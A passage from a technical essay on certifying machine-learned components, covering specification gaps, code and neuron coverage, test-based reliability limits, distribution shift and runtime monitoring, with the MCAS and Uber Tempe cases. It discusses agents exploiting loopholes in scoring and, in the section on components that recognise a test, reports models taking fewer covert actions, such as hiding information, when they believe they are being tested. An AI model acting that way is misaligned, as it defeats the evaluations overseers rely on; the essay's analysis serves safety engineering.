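The lesson about wrong requirements applies more strongly here than it did to MCAS. A flight-control law does one thing when its conditions are met, so a gap in its requirements causes harm only if the aircraft happens to encounter a situation they failed to cover. An agent can try many courses of action, and training that rewards a high score makes any action that raises the score more likely, including one that exploits a gap in the requirements. Stronger optimisation therefore makes it less safe to assume that an unlikely loophole will stay unused.

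Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and they often supply conditions that the user left out. Someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight to Rome doesn't usually need to add that it should leave from a nearby airport. This makes incomplete instructions far more workable than they would be for hand-written software, but the unstated part of the specification exists only in the model's parameters, where nobody can check it.

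Partial specifications offer some protection if engineers state them in terms that ordinary software can enforce. The company can make the test files read-only, keep a second set of tests that the agent never sees, and cap the agent's spending. Each of these measures rules out a known shortcut, regardless of what the agent learned in training. A rule such as "Do not mislead the user" is much harder to enforce, because the grounding problem applies to words as well as pixels.

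Researchers have barely begun to apply formal proof to that problem. The sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. To build each task, the designers generated rewordings of a sentence, converted each into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained the results. A tool can then prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box, but a user may still phrase the question in a way that falls outside it.

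## Review, traceability and repair when there are no meaningful lines of code

Engineers can sometimes find a fault by reading a component's code, even if its specification is incomplete. Someone reading a flight-control law may notice a bad condition that no test has triggered and correct it. Aviation relies heavily on this kind of review. A learned component also contains ordinary code, but that code can pass aviation's strictest coverage check while reviewers learn almost nothing about how the component behaves.

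### What reviewers do with lines of code

DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. At the upper levels engineers break each requirement into smaller ones, detailed enough to write code from, and record which code implements which requirement. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues explain in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) that this traceability runs in both directions, so every line of code must be justified by a requirement. Engineers can therefore find requirements that have not been implemented, as well as code that no requirement calls for, which may make the software do something nobody asked for.

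Engineers also write the tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests exercise. According to *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017), a gap in coverage indicates a missing requirement or unspecified behaviour. Engineers may not close the gap with tests written from the code. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written for the previous edition of the standard, explains that such tests cannot reveal a requirement the programmer forgot, and that testers tend to accept whatever the code outputs as correct.

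Level A software needs the strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a point where the program chooses between actions, and its conditions are the true-or-false facts that the choice depends on. The tests must make every condition and every decision come out both true and false, and must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. A simplified version of the MCAS rule has three conditions and needs four tests:

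| Test | Angle of attack above X | Pilot flying manually | Flaps up | Trim nose down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | yes |
| 2 | false | true | true | no |
| 3 | true | false | true | no |
| 4 | true | true | false | no |

Tests 2, 3 and 4 each differ from test 1 in one condition, and each time the result changes. Suppose a programmer had mistakenly written "angle above X, and either manual flight or flaps up". Test 1 alone would run the line without exposing the mistake, and adding test 2 would not expose it either. Test 3 would, because the faulty program would trim the nose down when it should not.

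Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) of a decision with $n$ conditions needs at least $n+1$ tests, while testing every combination needs $2^n$. Hayhurst and colleagues report that airborne software has contained decisions with more than 36 conditions. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, but MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

Full coverage gives a reviewer good reason to believe that the program contains no untested logic. It would not have revealed that MCAS relied on a single sensor, because the four tests take "angle above X" as given.

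### Why a neural network passes so easily

In a network built from ReLUs, most of the code is a loop. For each node, the program multiplies the inputs by the parameters and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, the program passes it on; otherwise it outputs zero. That decision has a single condition, so MC/DC requires one case where the total is above zero and one where it isn't. A single street image is processed by thousands of nodes and will almost certainly produce both cases.

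*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites earlier work in which one randomly chosen input covered all of a network's code. An untrained network with random parameters runs the same code and would reach full coverage just as easily, although it could not recognise anything. Code coverage cannot distinguish a trained network from an untrained one because they differ only in their parameters.

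*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) argues that treating every node as a separate decision makes full MC/DC either trivial or intractable. Networks built from smooth functions such as tanh have no branches to cover, while ReLU networks have too many on-off combinations to test.

Traceability fails for a related reason. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to link automatically trained parameters to particular functions of the network. Engineers cannot avoid the problem by classing the parameters as a configuration file, which DO-178C allows for data that alter a program's behaviour, because they would have to verify all the behaviour that the file produces. That is feasible for a small table but not for a large network.

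Dmitriev and colleagues still conclude that a network could meet every objective at level D, the lowest level with any effect on safety. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, and level D has no objectives for those. This reading of the standard is sound, but it works because level D does not require the kind of review that a network cannot undergo. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a follow-up, targets level C, where the objectives missing from level D apply. It describes the tracing as practically infeasible and excludes structural coverage from its scope as unrepresentative.

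### How much of the car standard survives

The car standard ISO 26262 also contains many methods that assume readable code. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, went through the 75 techniques in its software part. Of these, 34 apply to individual software units, the level at which they assumed engineers would use machine learning. They sorted the techniques into three groups:

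- Some work unchanged, mostly because they treat the component as a closed box. Testing inputs at the edge of their permitted range is one. So is fault injection, where engineers deliberately damage a component to see what happens, for instance by changing a network's parameters at random.
- Others need adapting. In a walk-through, colleagues go through the code together, which they cannot usefully do with a list of parameters.
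- About 40% do not apply at all. One is the rule against using the same variable name for two purposes, since a trained network has no such names.

This 40% comes from techniques that only make sense for code, whereas the later count by Salay and Czarnecki measured the effect of having no specification. Many of the highly recommended techniques that still apply belong to the lower safety levels, so they help least where a failure would do the most harm.

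Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki recommend that the standard state the purpose of each technique instead of its details. For example, the naming rule exists to make code clearer, so the standard could require any accepted way of improving clarity. That would remove a bias towards certain programming languages, but someone would still have to work out how to make a large network clear enough to review.

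### Neuron coverage

Researchers have tried to give networks a coverage measure of their own. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's nodes, or neurons, that at least one test input activates beyond a chosen threshold. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the set of test inputs, $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $t$ the threshold, then

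$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{\big|\{\,n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}\big|}{|N|}.$$

Unlike code coverage, neuron coverage varies between networks and between sets of tests. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits reached between 58% and 84% coverage on the three networks tested. But the result also depends on the activation threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which the same activations produce 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with 0.75.

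Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising coverage produces better tests. They modified adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause an error, so that the attacks also activated more neurons. This produced 2,095 test sets, with over 200,000 images, for eight networks. Higher coverage correlated strongly with finding more errors in only 2 of 64 results, and the correlation was negative in 33. The images also tended to look less natural.

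They found a correlation and do not call the measure useless. An attack had also provoked the errors they studied, which may differ from those a car meets on an ordinary street. Other experiments agree with them, though. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that sets of tests revealed, and found the measures poor indicators. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had adapted MC/DC to networks. In a small experiment with 200 sets of tests, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found a correlation of −0.54 between one such measure and the share of adversarial inputs in a set, although a useful measure should rise with that share.

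New measures keep appearing, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen. One of them, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), avoids thresholds by measuring how widely the neurons' outputs vary. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC can fall when engineers add tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's inventors chose to ignore any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The score also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when it has tested enough.

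Code coverage is an imperfect model for neuron coverage, since Harel-Canada and colleagues note that it may not correlate with finding defects either. But aviation uses code coverage mainly to expose code that no requirement accounts for. When the tests miss a line, a reviewer can ask what the line is for. The reviewer can't usefully ask this about an inactive neuron, because no engineer gave it a purpose.

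### What interpretability offers a reviewer

Interpretability research tries to determine what a network's internal activity represents. If it succeeded completely, it would restore much of what reviewers lost. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes an early success, a method that showed which parts of an image influenced a network trained to steer a car. The network had learned to respond to lane markings, road edges and parked vehicles. But Mohseni and colleagues judged that nobody had shown such methods to be complete enough for traceability, and that designers mostly used them to improve networks and seldom to support a safety assessment.

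Methods in use by 2025, especially for language models, separate a model's activity into a large number of "features", many of which match something a person can name, such as a city or a programming error. Researchers can trace which features contributed to a particular answer, then suppress one and see whether the answer changes. The main benefit for a reviewer is finding right answers reached for bad reasons. For example, a detector that recognises pedestrians mainly by the crossing they stand on might score well in tests and still miss someone who crosses elsewhere.

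Such an explanation applies to the inputs that the researchers examined, whereas a code review covers the whole program and can establish that a function is absent. People name features by looking at examples, so a name may be wrong or too narrow. The explanation may also no longer hold after an update. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki warn that retraining on slightly different data can rearrange a network's internal structure arbitrarily.

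*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) already allows for models that can't be fully explained, but expects extra safety measures for them. EASA also wants developers to document how they produced each version of a model, from data collection to the final parameters. An investigator can use that record to find a batch of badly labelled images, but it doesn't link a parameter to a requirement. The planned first edition of ED-324, the joint industry standard for machine learning in aviation, covers only levels C and D.

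### Deterministic, predictable and reviewable

When people complain about learned components, they often treat three properties as one. A component is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. It is predictable if people can tell what it will do with an input they have not tried. It is reviewable if people can read it and judge whether its logic is right.

Hand-written software can be nondeterministic and still be understandable from its code. The Therac-25's output depended on how fast the operator typed, but an engineer could read the code and find the race condition. A frozen pedestrian detector is deterministic, but nobody can read its parameters and work out what it will do with the next frame.

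Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that the outputs of learned components are "neither random nor unpredictable", because a model responds consistently to similar inputs. This holds for averages. A team that has tested a detector on enough representative images can predict its miss rate on similar ones quite well, but not which pedestrians it will miss. Adversarial attacks also show that two images can look identical to a person but receive different answers, so "similar" has to mean similar to the network, which people cannot easily judge.

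Language models that companies run for many users at once may not be deterministic. The best-known reason is that each word is picked by a weighted random draw, which the operator can switch off by always taking the highest-scoring word. Identical requests may still get different answers, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ comes out as 0.6. Servers process several users' requests together to save time, and the size of the group can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word is chosen when two have almost equal scores. Every later word depends on that choice, so the answers can drift far apart. The company may also have updated the model between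 requests.

Operators can remove most of this variation by fixing the model version and using software that always adds numbers in the same order, though such software usually runs somewhat slower. That would let an investigator replay the request that led to an accident, but it would not make the model easier to review.

### Repair

After the loss of Ariane 5, engineers could identify the unprotected number conversion and say what protection it needed. Patches to ordinary code can cause new faults, but a programmer can find the other parts of the program that use the changed lines and test those first.

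Suppose a detector misses people carrying mattresses. The usual repair is to collect more images of people with large objects and train again. But retraining adjusts parameters that the detector also uses to recognize cyclists, children and people in the rain. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki point out that training can give a different result even on unchanged data, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

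A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Overall accuracy can hide regressions. If $F$ is the share of cases that the update fixes and $R$ the share that it breaks, the error rate changes from $e_{\text{old}}$ to

$$e_{\text{new}} = e_{\text{old}} - F + R.$$

Suppose the old detector misses 500 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 400. The update may have fixed 100 cases and broken none, or fixed all 500 and broken 400 others. The miss rate falls from 5% to 4% either way, so the two rates show only that the regression rate is between 0% and 4% of all cases. To measure it, engineers have to run both versions on the same images and compare the answers one by one. A regulator deciding whether an updated component needs re-approval would need that comparison too.

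Even then, the comparison covers only the images in the test set. Engineers can add every failure they discover to the set and reject any update that brings one back. This practice transfers unchanged from conventional software, where programmers do the same with old bugs. But engineers can't narrow down where else an update might have done damage, as programmers can with a change to code.

Retraining may also fail to fix the fault it targets. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier study of two ways to generate difficult test images. One was guided by neuron coverage, and the other used the network's gradients, which show how to change an image to increase the network's error. Retraining on gradient-based images did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided method had found, so a network can improve on one kind of difficult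 image while remaining weak on another.

The alternative is to leave the network as it is and add a written rule that filters its output, such as the height limit for pedestrians. Engineers can read the rule, trace it to a requirement and cover it fully with tests, and it does not change the network's other outputs. The rule can remove false detections of pedestrians, but it cannot add a pedestrian the network missed because it works only on what the network detects.

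## Unbounded inputs and the limits of testing

When a team can neither fully specify a component nor review its logic, most of the evidence for its safety has to come from tests. Hand-written software was already too complex for tests to prove it very safe. A camera in a street produces numbers within known limits, as the inputs to a hand-written controller are, but there are far more of them and they combine in far more varied ways. The common view that tests show less about learned components because their inputs are unbounded overlooks both points.

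### Known limits and unknown variety

The Ariane 5 failure shows that even a controller with few inputs can receive a value its designers had not allowed for. The overflow happened in a function that aligned the navigation instruments before launch. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, explains that this function served no purpose after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an old Ariane 4 requirement, meant to make it easier to restart an interrupted countdown. Engineers had found seven variables that might overflow and protected four. The variable that overflowed was one of the other three, which they had judged safe. It had been safe on the slower Ariane 4.

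So the variable's limit was for a different rocket. Nobody tested the navigation unit with Ariane 5's flight path. The board found that engineers could have done so on the ground, by feeding in simulated acceleration signals while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation, and that this would have exposed the fault. The board also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its operating limits. One line would have covered this variable, and anyone could have compared it with the planned trajectory.

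Each pixel a pedestrian detector receives is three numbers between 0 and 255, whatever the camera is pointing at, so no value is ever out of range. An image of a million pixels can take $256^{3{,}000{,}000}$ different values, a number with more than seven million digits. The inputs aren't literally unbounded, and a flight computer reading a handful of 64-bit numbers also has far too many possible inputs to test them all. But a range check on Ariane 5 would have caught the dangerous value, while a range check on pixels accepts a clear street, a street in fog and random static. To specify useful limits for the detector, engineers would have to list the differences between streets that affect the network's output, and they don't know what all of those are.

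### What a clean test record proves

Since nobody can try every input, engineers try a sample and draw conclusions from it. Suppose a component fails on each trial with probability $p$, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes $n$ trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5% for some value of $p$, a clean record would be a surprising result, so engineers rule that value out. The largest value that they cannot rule out satisfies

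$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 trials without a failure, a team can claim at 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials don't show that. A single failure in $n$ trials raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, or about 1.6% for 300 trials.

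The best-known target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or $10^{-9}$ per hour. If each hour counts as a trial, showing this takes $3/10^{-9}$, or 3 billion, hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years. Even this strict target leaves about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure in a single system across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An aircraft has many systems, so the overall risk is higher.

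### Ordinary software had the same problem

Researchers established these limits for hand-written software in the early 1990s. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for more than a million years before its first failure. Testing ten copies at once would reduce that to about 114,000 years.

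Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined shortcuts. One is a reliability growth model, which uses the improvement after each repair to predict the effect of later repairs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would require running it for about 340,000 years. Another shortcut is to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. This helps much less if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, and experiments had shown that they do.

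Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after $t_0$ hours of running without failure. In their analysis, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A year without failure therefore justifies 50% confidence in another year without failure, and the same confidence in a billion failure-free hours requires observing that many first. Concluding more requires a strong prior belief that the software is reliable, and that belief needs evidence too. The obvious source is the record of a trusted development method. But if all we know about a method is that it has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the eleventh product falls short.

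Aviation has dealt with the problem by applying numerical failure targets only to hardware, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. For software, the standards require a stricter development process the worse the effects of a failure would be. Littlewood and Strigini objected that a strict process does not show that software meets a failure target. They returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that their basic message still held.

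Testing could never establish extreme reliability for hand-written software either. But confidence in flight software comes largely from detailed requirements, traceability and code review, and learned components lack much of that evidence. Tests therefore have to support more of the safety argument, although they could never support much of it for the most critical functions.

### How many miles a car would need

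Road vehicles have an easier target, the death rate of human drivers, which in the United States in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. This figure follows from the same $3/n$ rule. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

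That is the minimum, since it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Less serious events are common enough to measure. People suffer 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match that rate.

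Driverless taxi services have since covered well over 100 million miles, but they did so while carrying the public, and Kalra and Paddock asked how to show that the cars are safe before they carry passengers. The miles also come from many versions of the software. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is another long run without failures. Retraining can change a network's behaviour on any input, so strictly speaking the count of miles starts again with each new version.

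Simulation provides far more test miles for the same money. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but added that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment is trustworthy, including the program that decides if each answer is right. For a pedestrian detector, it is also uncertain whether the network responds to a simulated street as it would to a real one.

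### Whether the tests resemble use

All of these calculations assume that the test inputs come in the same proportions as the inputs in use. Pai's definition of a learned model's failure probability shows why this matters:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model gets input $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and $\Pr(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs. Training determines which inputs the model gets wrong, but how often those inputs occur depends on its surroundings. The earlier detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night, or 2.9% overall if 5% of them appear at night. In a northern winter, when perhaps 40% appear after dark, it misses 9.2%, even though its parameters are the same. Such a change in the mix of inputs is called distribution shift.

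Ordinary software can also become less reliable when its environment changes. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in a new environment from tests in an old one. But Ariane's engineers could have identified horizontal speed as the variable that had changed. A machine-learned detector may get worse because a new car model carries its camera lower, or because people start riding a new kind of scooter, and the team may not know that either change matters until the detector starts missing things.

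The $3/n$ rule also requires independent trials, and video frames aren't independent. An hour of video at thirty frames a second contains 108,000 frames. If the detector made no mistakes, using that number for $n$ would give a miss rate of at most 0.003%. But if the car passed only 200 people in that hour, a fairer value for $n$ is 200, which raises the bound to 1.5%.

### Whether nearby inputs give similar outputs

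An engineer who has loaded a bridge with 40 tonnes can assume that it will hold 30. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this reasoning could never be applied to software, because programs fail from particular combinations of events that are hard to foresee, and seldom because some measurable stress has grown too large.

Hand-written code can change behaviour abruptly at conditions that someone wrote down, such as whether the flaps are up, so testers can try both sides of each condition. The scores of a ReLU network change continuously with its inputs, but they can change steeply enough for adversarial attacks to work. Testers don't know where to look for these steep changes because the network has no written conditions to check.

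### Components that recognise a test

Testing also relies on the component not changing its behaviour because it is being tested. This is a safe assumption for most hand-written software, which contains no rule about tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars were an exception. In 2015 the company admitted that their software could recognise a laboratory emissions test and switch on the full pollution controls only then. Engineers had written that rule, so investigators could look for it in the code.

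A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone writing such a rule. Its training text includes descriptions of AI tests, and test scenarios often look artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose during an experimental OpenAI training run. Such measurements usually rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so they miss any recognition the model does not put into words. Some of the rise could also come from the model mentioning its suspicions more often.

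Recognising a test is a problem if it changes what the model does. Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that this happens. Models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, when they believed they were being tested.

If a model recognised a random fifth of its tests as tests and said so each time, testers could discard those and lose only a fifth of their sample. Recognition would be a more serious problem if it were concentrated in tests of dangerous behaviour, where the scenarios tend to be the most contrived. If a model recognised every test of that kind, no number of passes would show how it behaves in use. The $3/n$ rule does not account for this, because it covers only sampling error. Agents with access to other software could also interfere with the test.

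### Linking test results to system failures

Littlewood and Strigini's limit on what testing can show depends on how strong the claim is and how many tests a team can run, so testing may be enough to support modest claims about a learned component. Pai works through one such claim, for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are still expected to see the sign themselves, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure. Pai's safety analysis allows the detector to miss a sign in at most one in 5,000 taxi operations ($2 \times 10^{-4}$).

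The camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If each image has the same chance $p$ of a miss and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

This meets the target as long as $p$ is below about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and at that value the formula gives about one failure in 20,000. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten could therefore be good enough.

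The result relies heavily on independence, and Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not independent. Suppose that glare or dirt makes the network miss some signs in all 12 images, and it finds the others every time. Its miss rate per image could still be 10%, but the system would then fail at one sign in ten, 500 times as often as the target allows. Pai replies that independence serves only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify the component on realistic, correlated images. That is reasonable if they test the complete warning system as well as the network. By the $3/n$ rule, 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a failure would support the target directly. This would require a lot of taxiing, but far less than 340,000 years.

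For the network alone, Pai calculates that 26,393 independent samples would keep the measured miss rate within 0.012 of the true one, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger gap. Frames from a few videos would not count as independent samples. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which Pai plans to add.

The samples must also match the operational design domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measured the match for simplified relatives of ACAS Xu. They distinguish completeness, whether the data include all the relevant combinations of conditions, from representativeness, whether conditions occur in the right proportions. To check representativeness they divide the range of an input into bins. They then compare the expected share of data in each bin, $P(x)$, with the observed share,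 $Q(x)$, using a measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_{x} P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

A divergence of 0 is a perfect match, and Stefani and colleagues treat 0.5 or more as a failure. In their simulated encounters, the difference in altitude between the two aircraft filled 89.65% of the bins, but its divergence was 1.0382, a failure that counting filled bins alone would not have revealed. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the expected distribution extended to about 2,800 feet in either direction.

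The score still needs interpretation. The same altitude data scored "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V. A standard chi-squared test was not useful because, with almost two million rows, it rejected even an input that matched its expected distribution almost perfectly. The expected distributions came from expert judgement rather than flight records, so a bad score may mean the experts were wrong about the altitudes.

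For a camera, engineers would first have to choose descriptions such as light and weather, so this method would also miss any condition they left out.

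## Treating learned perception as an untrusted sensor

If tests can't show that a learned component is reliable enough, engineers can design the rest of the system to tolerate its errors. They have long done this with physical sensors. Boeing did not do it with MCAS, which acted on readings from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes without comparing them with the other's. Some engineers now propose treating a learned model's output like a sensor reading and checking it before the system acts on it.

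### What Boeing changed

An angle-of-attack vane is a small fin on the fuselage that lines up with the airflow. The FAA's (2020) review of the 737 MAX's return to service describes how false high readings from one vane triggered MCAS repeatedly. Each activation could move the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots then used their trim switches while the reading was still too high, MCAS reset and activated again five seconds later. It did not account for the stabilizer's current position, so the movements added up until the pilots could no longer counter them with the control column alone.

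Engineers have several standard defences against a bad sensor. They can fit two sensors, so that software can detect when one is wrong but not which, or three, so that it can take a vote. Engineers can also check each reading against physical limits and other instruments. *Flight of Failure* (Desmond, 2019), an editor's note in a Microsoft magazine for developers, suggested that MCAS could have considered airspeed, altitude and the pilots' commands. Finally, engineers can limit how much the system can do when every check has failed.

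The redesigned MCAS combines these defences:

- If the vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose that figure to allow for sensor tolerances and normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft.
- If the vanes roughly agree, the software takes the middle one of three numbers: the two readings and its own previous result. With readings of 3 and 8 degrees and a previous result of 3, it uses 3.
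- MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. A further limit disables it before the stabilizer moves too far for the pilots to control the aircraft with the column.
- Each of the two flight control computers checks the other's trim commands. Both calculate from the same data, so this catches a faulty computer but not a faulty vane.

If a vane's electrical circuit breaks, the aircraft detects the failure and the new MCAS can still run on the other vane. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because such a failure could cause only one activation. Comparing the two vanes is meant to catch what the FAA calls "valid erroneous" data, which are wrong readings that the electronics register as normal.

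Switching MCAS off is a reasonable response because pilots can fly without it. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same trouble, and the crew cut power to the trim motor and landed safely at their destination.

### From vanes to perception

*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) applies this approach to machine learning. It classes a learned component as one that "cannot be fully trusted" and adds a separate run-time monitor, which checks the component during operation and can block its output. The monitor doesn't need the component's parameters or training data, which suits companies that buy perception software from a supplier.

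Learned perception differs most from a sensor in how it fails. An angle-of-attack vane fails in a few known ways: a bird bends it, a wire breaks, or a repair leaves it miscalibrated, as happened on the Lion Air aircraft. Such a fault usually persists, so a mechanic can find it on the ground by holding the vane at a known angle and checking the reading. The FAA required this check on every 737 MAX before it flew again.

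A perception model can fail without any part being broken. It may miss a pedestrian in one frame and find her in the next, or miss her only against a particular background. Its wrong answers often look as reasonable as its right ones, and a self-test on stored images would show nothing unusual. A second angle-of-attack vane of the same design is useful because a bird that hits one vane will probably miss the other, but a second copy of a network makes the same mistake as the first on the same frame. Ariane 5 lost both its main and backup navigation units in this way because they ran the same software.

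### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that it reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

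| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
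| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it treated the woman as newly detected even though the sensors had followed her most of the way across the road. By the time it predicted a collision, avoiding her required harder braking than its design allowed. It then waited one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The design left such emergencies to the human operator, who was looking down. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

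A check on any single reading would have found nothing wrong, since vehicles and bicycles are both common on roads. But over several seconds the classifications were clearly unreliable, because a car doesn't turn into a bicycle. The software relied on each new label and discarded the earlier positions, which were better evidence of where the woman was going. Uber later changed the software to keep them. In Uber's simulation, the newer version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That version also recognised her as a pedestrian, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the positions helped.

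The car had a separate safety system, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but that system switched off whenever Uber's was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

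Limiting an automated system's authority is a safe default only where doing too little is less harmful than doing too much. It made MCAS safer because the pilots keep control of the aircraft when MCAS does less. The same kind of limit made Uber's car more dangerous, because the car braked less and hit the pedestrian harder.

### When two channels fail together

A second system such as Volvo's helps only when it works in the situations where the first one fails. Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared cause, such as glare that blinds two cameras at once. If $p$ is each channel's failure rate and $\beta$ the shared fraction, the chance that both fail is

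$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 \approx \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

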